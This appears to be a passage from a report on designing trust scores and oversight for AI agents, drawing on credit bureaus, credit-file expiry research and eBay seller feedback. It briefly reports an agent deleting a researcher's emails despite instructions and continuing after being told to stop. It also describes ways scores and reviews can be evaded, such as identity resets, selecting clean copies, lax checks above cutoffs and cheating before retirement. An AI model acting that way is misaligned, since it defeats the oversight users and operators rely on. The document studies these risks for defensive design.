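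Some users turn off approval requests when they get too many. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the users had approved actions automatically. In 31, the request showed a command without explaining what it would do to the files.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends rotating reviewers between tasks, choosing people with the relevant expertise, and separating them from anyone who benefits from an approval. Expertise appears to matter a good deal. Dissanayake and colleagues found that advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden mistakes and beginners 17%, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. An operator could also test its reviewers, as Anthropic did, by occasionally inserting a fake recommendation with an obvious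 flaw. If reviewers approve most of the fakes, their approval of a real recommendation is weak evidence that it is sound.

### Should suspension be automatic?

An agent that performs one action per second takes 3,600 actions while it waits an hour for a reviewer. If it behaves like the steady violator, 360 of those actions are violations. Yan describes an agent that began deleting a safety researcher's emails despite an instruction to ask first, and continued after she told it to stop.

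Anthropic's coding agent already loses some of its independence automatically. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, the agent must go back to asking the user to approve its actions. The single-lapse agent would never reach either limit, and the steady violator would reach the 20-block limit at action 200. Handing approval back to the user is a weakness because, by Anthropic's figures, the user catches far fewer dangerous commands than the classifier. The repeated blocks may make the user more careful, as the visible failures did with the programmers, but probably not for long.

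A temporary suspension would be safer after the events that Sato calls strongly negative, except for an unanswered request for help, which should not trigger it because the fault lies with the reviewer. Software would immediately lower the agent's ceiling to 1 and pause, but not cancel, the credentials the agent had passed on. The agent could finish or undo a change already under way if stopping halfway would do more harm. A person would then decide whether the reduction should last.

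Unlike the 15-minute quarantine in Microsoft's toolkit, this suspension should not end automatically. Lifting it would increase the agent's authority, so it would need the signed approval that the draft already requires. A false alarm would then keep the agent from working until someone reviewed it, which gives the operator a reason to have a reviewer available.

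## Credit files: how long a bad record counts and who may correct it

Sato's draft leaves the return of lost authority to a human reviewer, whereas an American borrower's credit score recovers through later payments and the passage of time, without a reviewer's decision. Federal law also limits how long credit bureaus, the companies that collect and sell records of people's borrowing, may report a default. Economists have studied what happens when these records disappear, and their work offers evidence on whether a bad mark should expire.

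### What goes into a credit score

The best-known American credit score, made by FICO, runs from 300 to 850. The formula is secret, but FICO publishes the weights of its five factors: payment history (35%), amounts owed (30%), length of credit history (15%), new credit (10%) and the mix of credit types (10%). Only payment history shows whether a borrower kept past promises. The other factors count because the score is a forecast. *What Happens When Information Leaves a Market* (Musto, 2004) explains that the score predicts how well somebody will repay over the next 24 months.

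myFICO's *How Credit Actions Impact FICO® Scores* simulates several events for two typical borrowers. One has a score of 607 and has missed payments before. The other has a score of 793 and a clean record going back 19 years.

| Event | Points lost from 607 | Points lost from 793 |
|---|---|---|
| Payment 30 days late | 17–37 | 63–83 |
| Payment 90 days late | 27–47 | 113–133 |
| Every credit card used up to its limit | 27–47 | 108–128 |

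Using a credit card up to its limit breaks no rule, yet it lowers the score of a borrower with a clean record more than a payment that is 30 days late. That makes sense in a forecast of default, but it would be confusing in a behavioural score. An agent with a large budget can do more damage than one with a small budget, whatever its record. An operator can manage that risk by limiting the budget, and keep the score as a measure of conduct.

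A late payment lowers the score of a borrower with a clean record far more than that of a borrower who has missed payments before. According to myFICO, the second borrower's score already reflects the earlier missed payments, so one more changes the forecast less. The moving average in Microsoft's toolkit has a similar effect, because each violation removes a tenth of the agent's current score. By contrast, a Beta score without forgetting falls less when an agent has a long clean record. With a penalty multiplier of 10, a first violation lowers the score by about 0.09 after 100 acceptable actions, but by only 0.01 after 1,000.

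The right pattern depends on whether the agent can change. Suppose a sound agent breaks a rule in 1% of its actions and a faulty one in 30%. If agents never change, 100 clean actions make it almost certain that an agent is sound, and one later violation hardly matters. But suppose a sound agent has a one in 1,000 chance of becoming faulty before each action, perhaps because someone changed one of its tools. Then, even after a long clean run, a single violation raises the chance that the agent is faulty from about 0.3% to 9%. In that case a sharp drop in the score is reasonable, as long as the score can recover if there are no more violations.

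### How long recovery takes

The Los Angeles Times (2011) reported FICO estimates that a homeowner with a score of 720 who falls 30 days behind on a mortgage loses 70 to 90 points and can take 30 months to regain them. A homeowner with a score of 780 loses 90 to 110 points and can take 36 months. Both regain a little under three points a month on average, so the longer recovery mostly reflects the larger loss. SmartCredit's *FICO Reveals Impact of Mortgage Delinquencies* (2011) gives FICO's recovery estimate for a homeowner with a score of 680 as nine months.

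FICO's *Research Looks at How Mortgage Delinquencies Affect Scores* found that a score can take seven to ten years to recover fully from a more serious default. It also found that a moderate and a severe default can lower a score by nearly the same amount but take very different times to repair. A designer could copy this by letting evidence of grave violations fade more slowly. With a forgetting factor of 0.999 for grave violations and 0.99 for minor ones, a grave violation would lose half its weight after about 693 actions, compared with about 69 for a minor one.

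FICO's estimates come from simulations in which the borrower pays every later bill on time, which real borrowers often don't do. Brevoort and Cooper (2010), in *Foreclosure's Wake*, followed about 345,000 Americans whose lenders had begun to foreclose on their homes. Over 60% of those with scores below 660 before the trouble began regained their old score within two years, compared with 10% of those who had started at 660 or above. A third of the higher-scoring group never regained their old score during the study, even when the records covered ten years after the foreclosure.

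The foreclosure mark explains only part of why scores stay low. More than seven years after the foreclosure, when the mark had left the file, scores were still 50 to 75 points below their expected path. Brevoort and Cooper attribute this gap to new missed payments. Among borrowers with high initial scores, about 10% were seriously behind on some debt five years before the foreclosure, and about twice as many were eight to ten years after it. Even people with no earlier missed payments became less reliable.

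A slow recovery can therefore mean that a score is working properly or that the penalty made matters worse. A low score makes credit more expensive, which leaves a household less able to cope with the next financial setback. Brevoort and Cooper could not separate these explanations. An operator can separate them more easily by giving a restricted agent the same test tasks it handled before the restriction. If it still does them well, the restriction itself (a missing tool, for example) may be causing its new failures.

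### Seven years, or ten for bankruptcy

Under the U.S. Code's *Requirements relating to information contained in consumer reports*, a credit bureau may not report a bankruptcy more than ten years after the court's order, or most other negative information after seven years. These limits restrict what bureaus report but don't require anyone to delete records. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's guide *How long does negative information remain on my credit report* notes that bureaus may keep old information on file and still report it for certain purposes, such as an application for a job that pays more than $75,000 a year. Musto adds that a lender may refuse a customer because of an older bankruptcy that the lender itself recorded.

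Bureaus can also remove marks early. *Credit Report Information*, from the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the District of Nevada, says the larger bureaus drop Chapter 13 bankruptcies, in which debtors repay part of what they owe, after seven years instead of ten. They do this to encourage debtors to choose Chapter 13 over Chapter 7, which cancels most debts at once.

Each mark on a credit file has its own expiry date, whereas a French driver's new offence delays the return of all the missing points. Suppose that every action in the two test records is a monthly payment. In the single-lapse record, the missed payment leaves the file after 84 months, so the file is clean for the last 16 payments. The steady violator always has eight or nine missed payments on file, because new ones arrive as old ones expire. Each lender chooses its own cutoff, so there is no single tolerated violation rate, but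 a lender that requires a clean file would never accept the steady violator.

### What happens when a bad mark disappears

Musto used the ten-year limit as a natural experiment. The law sets the removal date years in advance, so a sudden rise in a score on that date is not caused by the person's behaviour. The main data covered 44,353 people with a Chapter 7 bankruptcy on file in 1994 and 20,000 without one. Musto compared score changes in the tenth year after people's debts were cancelled, when the bankruptcy came off their files, with score changes in other years.

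People whose records were otherwise good gained most. Former bankrupts whose scores were already in the 40th to 50th percentile moved past another 19% of the general population. Those in the bottom tenth gained almost nothing, because their files contained many other negative entries. Lenders responded quickly. Among former bankrupts with scores in roughly the 33rd to 50th percentile, total credit card limits rose by about $1,800 on average, and about one person in four got an extra card in the first year.

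The rise in scores disappeared within a year of the removal, and after 18 months scores were about ten points lower than the original scores predicted. By September 1997, people whose mark had been removed owed about $8,200 more than their earlier debts and scores predicted, and were more likely to be behind on a payment. Musto concludes that removal led lenders to offer these people too much credit.

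The evidence that lenders were misled is stronger than the evidence that removing the bankruptcy mark caused later defaults. Musto measured the immediate effect by comparing former bankrupts with one another, but measured the later effects by comparing them with people who had never had a bankruptcy on file. Former bankrupts may have been riskier than their scores suggested even with the mark in place, in which case the second comparison would wrongly attribute that difference to the mark's removal. In a smaller sample with monthly records, only 96 people lost the mark, and the rise in late payments after two years was not quite statistically significant.

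A jump of 19 percentiles also shows how much weight a nine-year-old bankruptcy still carried. When a mark expires while it still carries weight, the score gives a false impression of sudden improvement. If the mark's weight in an agent's score shrinks gradually to almost nothing, the score does not jump when the mark expires.

#### Effects on work

Old defaults can affect jobs as well as loans. *The Labor Market Impacts of Credit Market Information* (Bos, Breza and Liberman, 2016) cites a survey in which 47% of American firms checked the credit records of job candidates. The paper matches Swedish credit records with tax and employment data to study a change in how long past defaults stayed on credit reports. It reports that people whose defaults disappeared sooner were more likely to have a job and less likely to be self-employed, and that they earned more.

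An American study, *Bad Credit, No Problem*, compared people whose bankruptcies disappeared from their credit reports after seven years with people whose bankruptcies stayed for ten. Removal increased borrowing considerably but had no measurable effect on employment or earnings. The study's explanation is that, among otherwise similar people, a past bankruptcy that no longer appears on the report still predicts trouble with credit but does not predict how well someone will do at work.

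The two countries' results may differ because of their hiring practices or the kinds of default involved. For agents, the American result supports Sato's advice to keep separate records for different kinds of work.

#### Who pays for a clean slate

When lenders can no longer see who defaulted, they treat people who defaulted and similar people who did not more alike. In 2012, Chile made its credit bureaus stop reporting past defaults for 2.8 million people who owed relatively small amounts. According to Zimmerman's *The Equilibrium Effects of Asymmetric Information*, these people were about 67% of all borrowers in default.

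*The Equilibrium Effects of Information Deletion* (Liberman, Neilson and colleagues, 2018) estimated how risky each borrower would look to a lender with and without the deleted records. Borrowers who looked safer after the deletion increased their borrowing by 11.8%, and those who looked riskier reduced theirs by 6.4%. Total borrowing fell by 3.5%, which suggests that the borrowers who looked riskier accounted for much more of the lending. If the total change is a weighted average of the two, their share was about 84%.

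The largest increases in apparent risk were among poorer people with short credit histories who had never defaulted. They had little else on file to distinguish them from the defaulters. In Chicago Booth's *Why Wiping People’s Credit History Hurts the Most Vulnerable*, Zimmerman concludes that restricting information often hurts the kind of people it is meant to help.

In 2017, American credit bureaus removed court judgments and other public records, except bankruptcies, from people's files. *The Equilibrium Effect of Information in Consumer Credit Markets* found that people who had such a record removed were 1.2 percentage points more likely to have a credit card a year later. Their card limits and card debt both rose by 6%. Among people who had never had such a record, credit shifted from parts of the market where these records had been common to parts where they had been rare.

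*Data and Welfare in Credit Markets* (Jansen, Nagel and colleagues, 2022) is more favourable to removing bankruptcies from credit files. It estimates a substantial gain for former bankrupts and only a modest loss to society as a whole. A government that cares most about former bankrupts may want that trade-off. An operator has less reason to accept it, because losing work does not cause an agent the hardship that losing credit causes a household.

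The same pooling would happen in a register of agents. Suppose 90 agents break rules in 2% of their actions, ten do so in 10%, and the register deletes all violations. A user who knows only the overall rate would expect 2.8% from every agent. If that user's limit is 2.5%, the 90 better agents lose work they would have got with a complete record. If the limit is 3%, the user also accepts the ten bad agents. Reducing the weight of old violations while keeping their dates visible avoids most of this problem.

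### Can forgetting improve behaviour?

Musto points out that the prospect of a clean file might encourage former bankrupts to borrow carefully, so that nothing else is on file when the bankruptcy record is removed. But it might also make people more willing to declare bankruptcy.

*Bankruptcy* (Elul and Gottardi, 2015) models this tradeoff mathematically. Forgetting a default lightens the punishment, which weakens the incentive to avoid defaulting. But it also puts risky borrowers who have defaulted back among safer ones, which gives them a reputation worth protecting. If borrowers care enough about the future, and careless behaviour does not waste too much, the best policy includes some forgetting. No lender would forget voluntarily, because each one profits from using the information, so the government has to impose the rule.

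FICO's simulation illustrates the second effect. The borrower at 607 loses 17 to 37 points for another late payment, while the borrower at 793 loses 63 to 83. Raising somebody's score towards 793 therefore increases the number of points they would lose for the next lapse. The comparison is rough, because a point can matter much more near a lender's cutoff than elsewhere.

For agents, this argument applies mainly to operators. If a permanent mark keeps an agent from winning valuable work, its operator has little reason to pay for better safeguards. Letting the mark expire would restore that reason. But reducing the mark's weight after a successful repair and a new test would give the operator the same incentive without taking the information away from users.

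### What users do once a score passes the cutoff

myFICO claims that 90% of top lenders use its scores. Many apply them as simple cutoffs. Musto quotes the credit card company NextCard, which in 2001 limited new accounts to people with scores above 680. A fixed cutoff also protects a lender against accusations of discrimination, because the FICO score does not use characteristics such as race or sex.

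Lenders may stop looking for other signs of trouble once an applicant's credit score is above the cutoff. In *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?*, Keys, Mukherjee, Seru and Vig (2010) studied American mortgages on either side of 620, a common cutoff. Borrowers at 619 and 621 are almost equally risky on paper, so they should default at about the same rate. But among loans with little documentation, those just above 620 defaulted about 10% to 25% more often than those just below it. Keys and colleagues argue that lenders checked borrowers above the cutoff less carefully because they could more easily sell those loans to investors, who would then bear the losses from defaults.

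Bubb and Kaufman (2014), in *Securitization and Moral Hazard*, dispute the cause, arguing that lenders adopted the 620 cutoff because Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two large government-backed mortgage buyers, recommended closer checks below it. Checking costs money and is most useful for risky applicants, so a lender might follow such a rule even for loans it meant to keep. In parts of the market, they found a jump in defaults at the cutoff without a matching jump in the share of loans that lenders sold.

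Both explanations involve looser checks above the cutoff, which is the part relevant to agents. Suppose agents with scores of 0.69 and 0.71 both attempt a violation in 5% of their actions. If an operator reviews every action by agents below 0.70, and the reviewers stop 60% of attempted violations, the agent at 0.69 completes violations in 2% of its actions, while the agent at 0.71, whose actions nobody reviews, completes them in 5%.

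The score then also becomes less accurate. If most bad marks come from reviewers, an agent above the cutoff stops getting them, and its score rises even though its conduct has not improved. The operator could prevent this by reviewing a random tenth of the actions by agents above the cutoff and counting each violation found there as about ten.

### Who may correct a file

A borrower can dispute an entry with both the bureau and the lender that reported it. According to myFICO, both must review the dispute and correct confirmed errors. Federal law generally gives the bureau 30 days to investigate, and the bureau must correct or delete an entry that it finds is wrong or cannot verify. The CFPB says bureaus must also follow reasonable procedures to make their reports as accurate as possible.

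A person has no right to have an accurate bad mark removed before it expires, even after paying the debt or a credit repair company. Courts also have limited power over credit files. The U.S. Bankruptcy Court, District of Nevada, says it has no jurisdiction over the credit bureaus, even though they report bankruptcies from courts like it.

Errors in credit files are common enough to justify letting people dispute them. The Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, described a study of 1,001 people in its 2012 report to Congress. With expert help, 26% of them found at least one error that could matter to a lender. After disputes, 21% of participants had their file changed, 13% had their score change, and about 5% moved into a better risk category.

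Correcting a recorded violation and forgiving it are separate decisions, and a trust system for agents needs both. A correction applies when the violation never happened or a different agent committed it. The operator should then remove the violation from the log and recalculate the score from the remaining entries. Forgiveness leaves the violation in the log but reduces its consequences, for example because the operator has repaired the fault.

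A signed log can prove that an agent sent a file to an outside address, but whether that was a violation may depend on what a user had permitted. The operator should send a dispute to a different judge from the one that made the original judgment. Thirty days is also too long to wait for a decision when an agent acts every second. Until the new judge decides, the operator could label the bad mark as disputed and restrict only the kind of action in question.

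The American rule that a disputed entry must be deleted if nobody verifies it in time would be easy to abuse in a register of agents. A program can file thousands of disputes an hour, so an operator could erase records of true violations by filing more disputes than the register can check. A small deposit for each dispute, returned if the dispute succeeds, would make this expensive.

### An invitation to credit bureaus

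Hood explicitly models agent scoring on the credit industry. Version 03 of the AGTP trust draft, dated 30 October 2026, invites the credit bureaus Experian, Equifax and TransUnion, as well as new companies, to issue trust scores. Each issuer would gather signed evidence of an agent's conduct and apply its own formula. Issuers could score the same agent differently, and users would decide which issuers to believe.

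Hood treats the formula as the issuer's intellectual property but recommends that issuers publish a description of the algorithm, its weights and how often they update the score. FICO discloses less. Publishing the weights would help operators contest a score, but it would also help operators who want to raise an agent's score without improving the agent's conduct.

Every score must include the time the issuer calculated it, and the issuer's signature covers both, so an agent cannot attach a new date to an old score. Users must treat an undated score as missing. The draft also recommends a maximum age for scores, with shorter limits for riskier actions. The table shows how many actions an agent could take within each limit at one action per second.

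| What the agent wants to do | Maximum age of its score | Actions within that time |
|---|---|---|
| Read or search | 24 hours | 86,400 |
| Run a task with no outside effects | 1 hour | 3,600 |
| Change something outside | 5 minutes | 300 |
| Delegate with elevated authority | 1 minute | 60 |
| Buy or make a financial transaction | 30 seconds | 30 |

These limits conflict with another recommendation in the draft, that issuers update purchasing agents' scores at least every five minutes. If an issuer updates a score only every five minutes, it is recent enough for a purchase for just 30 seconds after each update, and the agent cannot buy anything for the other 90% of the time. Updating every 30 seconds would solve this but require ten times as many calculations.

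A recent score can also rest on old evidence. The required date shows when the issuer calculated the score, and an issuer could recalculate it from the same month-old record every 30 seconds. If the judge takes an hour to report violations, a new score leaves out any from the last hour. A second date, showing when the newest evidence arrived, would reveal the delay.

The invitation to rival bureaus isn't yet practical, because an independent bureau has no obvious way to publish a competing score. For now, a score may appear only in the agent's identity document, which has room for one score and carries one issuer's signature. The draft defines that issuer as the authority that also verified the agent's identity at registration, if any authority did. Hood leaves separate score documents, and a method for combining scores from several issuers, to later versions.

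The draft's most important omission is a method for calculating behavioural history. It lists what the calculation should include, such as attempts to exceed permissions or budgets, appropriate requests for human help, and time in service. But it gives no weights, forgetting factor or expiry date, and Hood lists the method as an open item. A score therefore can't be calculated from either test record.

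Hood advises that weak identity evidence should pull down the total, but gives no similar advice for bad behaviour. In Hood's example, an agent scores 0.95 for provenance, 0.80 for attestation (technical proof of what software is running), 0.70 for behavioural history and 0.85 for compliance. If an issuer took a plain average, cutting behavioural history to zero would still leave a total of 0.65, well above the neutral score of 0.50, so the average would have the same fault as the weighted sum in Microsoft's toolkit.

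One of Hood's examples of using a score is to accept every request from agents above a threshold and send the rest to human review. That would recreate the conditions at the credit score cutoff of 620, with no checks on agents just above the threshold.

### Where agents differ from borrowers

Agent trust scores resemble credit scores in how information moves. Many parties observe the subject, specialists combine their reports, and users who have never dealt with the subject set their own cutoffs. The comparison is weaker when it comes to checking accuracy. Lenders eventually learn whether a borrower repaid, so they can compare one bureau's forecasts with another's. Issuers of agent scores have no such shared outcome, but they could create one by using each score to predict something specific, such as the chance of a confirmed violation in the next 1,000 actions.

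An agent can also escape a bad record more easily than a borrower, who has one credit file for life and would struggle to get another. Hood's draft recommends that new agents start between 0.40 and 0.60, so a low-scoring agent can gain by resetting its identity, as it can in Microsoft's toolkit. The draft does include an identifier for an agent's owner, which a bureau could use to keep a file on the owner as well. If an owner often abandoned agents with bad records, the next agent would then start with a lower score.

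Copying agents creates a problem that no credit bureau has faced. Suppose an operator runs 1,000 copies of an agent that breaks a rule at random in 10% of its actions. After ten actions each, about 349 copies would have clean files. The operator could retire the others and offer the survivors as agents with perfect records, although they are no better than the rest. A combined file would contain about 1,000 violations in 10,000 actions. Bureaus would therefore need to combine the records of agents that share a model, instructions and tools, and to keep the records of retired copies.

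A fixed period of seven years is unsuitable for AI agents because few will keep the same model for that long, so their marks would outlast the software whose behaviour they record. Mittal's rule, under which evidence expires when the version changes, would fit better, as long as the operator first tests the new version for the old fault.

Hood praises the bureaus' experience with disputes and corrections, but the draft contains no procedure for disputing an agent's score and does not list one among its open items. An operator whose agent received a false mark would have to rely on whatever process the issuer chose to offer.

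## eBay seller feedback: the cost of a bad mark and the temptation to spend a good name

For years, buyers on the online marketplace eBay who gave a seller a bad rating could get one in return, whereas lenders have little reason to fear retaliation from the borrowers they report to a credit bureau. The buyer and seller could then agree to erase both ratings. Economists have also used eBay's public records to measure how much a good reputation earns sellers, how much a bad mark costs them and how they behave when they are about to leave the site.

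### How the feedback score works

After an auction, eBay originally let the buyer and the seller rate each other +1, 0 or −1 and add a one-line comment. A user's score was the number of different people who had left a positive rating minus the number who had left a negative one (Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2006, *The value of reputation on eBay*). New users started at zero, and so did anyone who registered again under another name.

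A net score like this is very lenient, because it keeps rising at any violation rate below 50%. Suppose that each action in the two test records is a sale to a different buyer, who always leaves a correct rating. The single-lapse record ends with a score of 199. The steady violator gains eight points in every ten sales and has 800 after 1,000 sales, so it looks much more reputable.

In 2003 eBay began to show the percentage of positive ratings beside the net score. On that measure the single-lapse seller has 99.5% and the steady violator has 90%. A score of 90% is poor by eBay's standards, since sellers received negative ratings in only about 1% of transactions. However, only about half of buyers left any feedback. At the time of the study, eBay did not penalise sellers for a bad reputation unless it suspected fraud, so any other penalty depended on buyers noticing the percentage and acting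 on it.

### What an established name is worth

Sellers with good ratings may also write better descriptions and answer questions faster, so simply comparing prices would exaggerate the value of the ratings. Resnick and colleagues avoided this by having one person, their co-author John Swanson, sell under several names. Swanson was a postcard dealer with a score above 2,000 and a single negative rating. He opened seven new accounts and sorted vintage postcards into 200 matched pairs of lots. He chose at random which lot in each pair to sell under his established name, and listed the other under a new name two weeks earlier or later. He gave every buyer the same service.

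Swanson sold 63% of his lots under the established name and 56% under the new names. Buyers were willing to pay 8.1% more under the established name, or about $1.20 on a typical $15 lot. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% range from about −1% to 19%. Some of the premium may reflect buyers' past dealings with Swanson rather than the public score, because his earlier customers were more common among bidders on the established account.

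In a second experiment, Resnick and colleagues gave three of the new accounts one or two negative ratings. eBay accepted feedback only from people who had completed an auction, a safeguard against fabricated reviews, which also threaten registers of AI agents. The experimenters got around this rule by buying lots from their own accounts. Swanson then listed 35 more matched pairs. Accounts with negative ratings sold 40% of their lots, while clean accounts sold 46%. That difference could easily be chance, and the prices buyers would pay did not measurably differ.

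Resnick and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that buyers looked only at the net score and did not click through to the details. A score of 11 could mean 11 positive ratings, or 12 positive and one negative. Buyers who ignored the difference were making a mistake. Among eBay sellers with 5 to 20 positive ratings, 0.71% of sales by those with a clean record led to a neutral or negative rating, compared with 2.5% for those with one earlier blemish. Among sellers with at least 500 positive ratings, none of the 658 sales led to a neutral or negative rating, with or without an earlier blemish. An operator who shows only an agent's total score therefore hides violations in short records, where they are most informative.

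### After the first bad mark

*The Dynamics of Seller Reputation* (Cabral and Hortacsu, 2010) followed eBay sellers over time and found a much larger effect. A seller's sales grew by 5% a week before the first negative rating and shrank by 8% a week after it. At those rates, a seller with 100 sales a week would reach 163 after ten weeks of growth, or fall to 43 after ten weeks of decline.

The two studies measure different things. In the postcard experiment, the negative ratings were fake and the service stayed the same. Real negative ratings often follow a decline in service, which may itself drive customers away. They are also more likely to arrive during an unusually busy period, after which sales would slow somewhat anyway. The fall in growth after a real negative rating is therefore probably larger than the harm done by the rating alone. Buyers may also have responded more once eBay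 displayed the percentage. Resnick and colleagues cite an early version of the Cabral and Hortacsu study, in which the share of negative ratings affected prices only after that change.

Later negative ratings arrived 25% faster than the first and did much less damage to sales. They may have arrived faster because sellers with a blemished record have less to protect and so take less care, although buyers may also complain more readily once someone else has.

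Each extra negative rating harms an eBay seller less than the one before, so sellers have less reason to keep trying. Quebec drivers near the points limit became more careful, probably because each extra point harmed them more. An operator would likewise have less reason to prevent further violations if an agent's trust score fell steeply at the first violation and barely moved at the third. A firm limit or an escalating penalty would restore that incentive.

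### Spending a reputation before leaving

Cabral and Hortacsu also found that sellers with lower reputations were more likely to leave eBay, and that sellers received negative feedback at a higher rate just before leaving than over their whole time on the site. Illness or money trouble may have caused both the bad service and the departure in some cases, but a seller who plans to leave also has a motive to cheat.

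A good reputation earns a seller money only through future sales. Suppose a seller can gain $15 by taking a buyer's money and sending nothing, but would then lose a premium of $1.20 on every later sale. A seller who expects to make 1,000 more sales would lose $1,200 by cheating, while one who expects to make only 12 more would lose $14.40, which is less than the $15 gained.

The same calculation shows that even a seller who plans to stay can be tempted to cheat. A single $5,000 order would tempt the seller with 1,000 sales ahead. Reputation deters cheating only when the transaction is worth less than the reputation, so an operator should cap the value of any one action, however high the agent's score.

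An AI agent is retired or replaced where a human seller would leave the market. The operator, who knows the date in advance, is usually the one with a motive to exploit the agent's good reputation before then, although language-model sellers in simulated markets can plan for a last round themselves. A marketplace could require a deposit and return it only after the deadline for complaints about the agent's last job.

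### Why a reputation wears out

Even a seller who plans to stay forever has a reason to let standards slip. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004) proved in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* that when others see only imperfect evidence of how someone behaves, that person cannot permanently keep a reputation for acting against their short-term interest.

One example can describe a seller who chooses between high and low effort while each buyer chooses whether to trust the seller.

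| | Buyer trusts | Buyer is cautious |
|---|---|---|
| High effort | Seller 2, buyer 3 | Seller 0, buyer 2 |
| Low effort | Seller 3, buyer 0 | Seller 1, buyer 1 |

Low effort always earns the seller one point more, so in a single sale the seller chooses low effort and the buyer is cautious. Both would do better if the seller chose high effort and the buyer trusted the seller.

Now suppose buyers believe that the seller might be a committed type, who always makes a high effort regardless of the cost. A strategic seller, who cares only about payoffs, can profit from this belief by imitating the committed type, and a patient one does so at first. The imitation then breaks down in three steps:

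1. Suppose that high effort leads to a bad review in 2% of sales and low effort in 50%. A strategic seller who makes a low effort once in every 100 sales gets bad reviews in 2.48% of sales instead of 2%.
2. A buyer who is 90% sure that the seller is committed, and then sees another bad review, should still be 88% sure, because a committed seller gets almost as many. A single lapse therefore costs the seller almost nothing.
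3. Over 10,000 sales, the lapses add up. The strategic seller gets about 248 bad reviews, while a committed one would get about 200. That difference is too large to put down to luck, so buyers eventually discover that the seller is strategic.

A seller could avoid discovery only by becoming indistinguishable from the committed type. But buyers would then trust the seller regardless of the next review, so the seller would have no reason to make an effort.

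The proof by Cripps and colleagues assumes that the seller stays in the market, that the seller's type never changes and, in the main version, that each buyer buys only once. It also assumes that reviews remain public forever, that any review can follow any level of effort, and that the seller's effort can be inferred over time from the frequencies of different reviews. The result can fail with perfect monitoring, because a single lapse would expose the seller, and fear of exposure can sustain high effort indefinitely. Mechanical checks on an AI agent therefore have another advantage over a model judge, because an operator can't dismiss a recorded transfer to a forbidden address as the judge's mistake.

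Some cooperation can continue after the seller loses the reputation. In the example, if reviews are informative enough and the seller is patient enough, the two sides can settle into a pattern where the seller puts in high effort half the time and each buyer's trust depends on the latest review.

The theory applies more to an agent's operator than to the agent, unless the agent weighs future permissions against present gains. An operator who has earned a good record with an expensive model could quietly send one task in 100 to a cheaper one. Cripps and colleagues suggest that reputations last only if buyers stay unsure of the seller's type, for example because types can change. Software updates create similar uncertainty about an AI agent.

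### How hiding old ratings can help

A marketplace can also keep buyers in doubt by limiting what they see. *Sustainable reputations with rating systems* (Ekmekci, 2011) considers a marketplace that records every past result but shows buyers only one of a finite number of ratings. If buyers initially believe the seller may be committed to good conduct, a suitable rating system can sustain the seller's reputation. Whatever has happened before, the seller then expects to earn almost as much as it would if it could bind itself to good conduct.

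In a system with three ratings (high, medium and low), a buyer who sees "high" cannot tell whether the seller has made 50 sales or 50,000, so even a long record never makes the buyer certain of the seller's type. A drop to "medium" always hurts the seller, because buyers cannot weigh it against thousands of earlier successes. Recovery is also worthwhile, because a seller who returns to "high" looks the same as one who never left it. Elul and Gottardi make a similar argument for erasing defaults from credit files, since a clean file gives a borrower something to protect.

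Ekmekci proves that such an outcome is possible, but not that buyers and sellers will settle on it. Hiding information can improve on full disclosure only if there is some initial chance that the seller is committed. A system that is good for sellers is also not necessarily the best for buyers, and Ekmekci constructs other rating systems that make almost all buyers better off and the seller worse off.

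An operator could use a coarse rating to set permissions and keep the full log for auditors, but someone still has to decide how many past results the rating should reflect.

### How much history should a score show?

Dellarocas (2003) concludes in *Efficiency and Robustness of Binary Feedback Mechanisms in Trading Environments* that showing only a seller's latest rating can work as well as showing all of them. In the model, a marketplace displays the number of negative ratings among a seller's last *N*. Each new rating replaces one of the *N* at random. Careful service costs the seller *c* and leads to a bad result with probability α, while careless service costs nothing extra and leads to a bad result with the higher probability β.

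A bad rating deters carelessness if the expected loss at least equals the effort saved. For a patient seller, its total cost over later sales must therefore be at least

c / (β − α)

With α = 2% and β = 50%, this comes to $2.08 for every dollar of effort. If only the latest rating is visible, the next price has to fall by the full $2.08. If 100 ratings are visible, a bad one stays for 100 sales on average, so each of those sales only has to bring in about two cents less. The total is the same, which is why the number of visible ratings makes no difference.

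Unfair bad ratings do limit the system. Even a careful seller sometimes gets one, such as when a parcel goes missing in the post, and then loses income for a while. Compared with a market in which sellers could bind themselves to careful service, the average loss per sale is αc / (β − α), or about four cents for every dollar of effort. If unfair ratings rose from 2% to 5%, the loss would be about 11 cents. Showing a longer history would not reduce it. *Reputation Mechanism Design in Online Trading Environments with Pure Moral Hazard*, the version Dellarocas published in 2005, confirms both conclusions.

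These results hold only if buyers value good service enough relative to the seller's cost of providing it. The required ratio depends on how many ratings are visible. If the seller values each sale at 99.9% of the one before, buyers must value a good result at more than 4.3 times the cost of effort when one rating is visible, and more than 8.7 times when 1,000 are.

A short window also makes it cheaper to deter sellers from resetting their identities. Dellarocas recommends starting newcomers with the worst possible profile, so that nobody gains by registering again. Honest newcomers then have to work their way up. In the example, they lose about $2 in income for every dollar of effort per sale if one rating is visible, and about $63 if 30 are.

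In the model, prices fall after a bad rating because buyers expect worse service, and the seller does become careless more often. Operators should not copy this feature, since they can penalise a violation by restricting what the agent may do, with no need for further misconduct.

#### When a longer history is better

Dellarocas assumes that buyers know every seller's abilities and costs, so ratings serve only to discourage cheating. But AI agents differ in competence, and a single rating is weak evidence of it. For example, the steady violator's latest rating is positive 90% of the time.

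*Learning from Online Ratings* (2024) estimates that after 25 transactions, a buyer has a more than 95% chance of correctly identifying an eBay seller's type from the ratings. Agents may need more or fewer transactions, because the evidence needed depends on how different the types are.

*Optimal Windows for Aggregating Ratings in Electronic Marketplaces* (Aperjis and Johari, 2010) studies systems that show a seller's average rating over a fixed number of past transactions, called the window. It suggests ways to choose the window that makes honesty the more profitable choice under the widest range of conditions. One important condition is the seller's patience. Suppose prices rise and fall in proportion to the average. Lengthening the window from one sale to 100 makes a bad rating lower the average by a hundredth as much, but for a hundred times as many sales. The bad rating then costs only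 about 5% less to a seller who values each sale at 99.9% of the one before, but 90% less to a seller who values each sale at 90% of the one before.

An operator could therefore keep two measures of an agent's behaviour, one over a short period so that each violation counts immediately, and one over a long period to show what kind of agent it is.

### How sellers obtained withdrawals

All of these models depend on buyers reporting bad results, but many eBay buyers had a reason not to. Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (2009) explain in *Engineering Trust* that feedback distorts the record when each side gives it in response to the other's. A buyer who left a negative rating risked receiving one in return, and could avoid that by leaving no rating.

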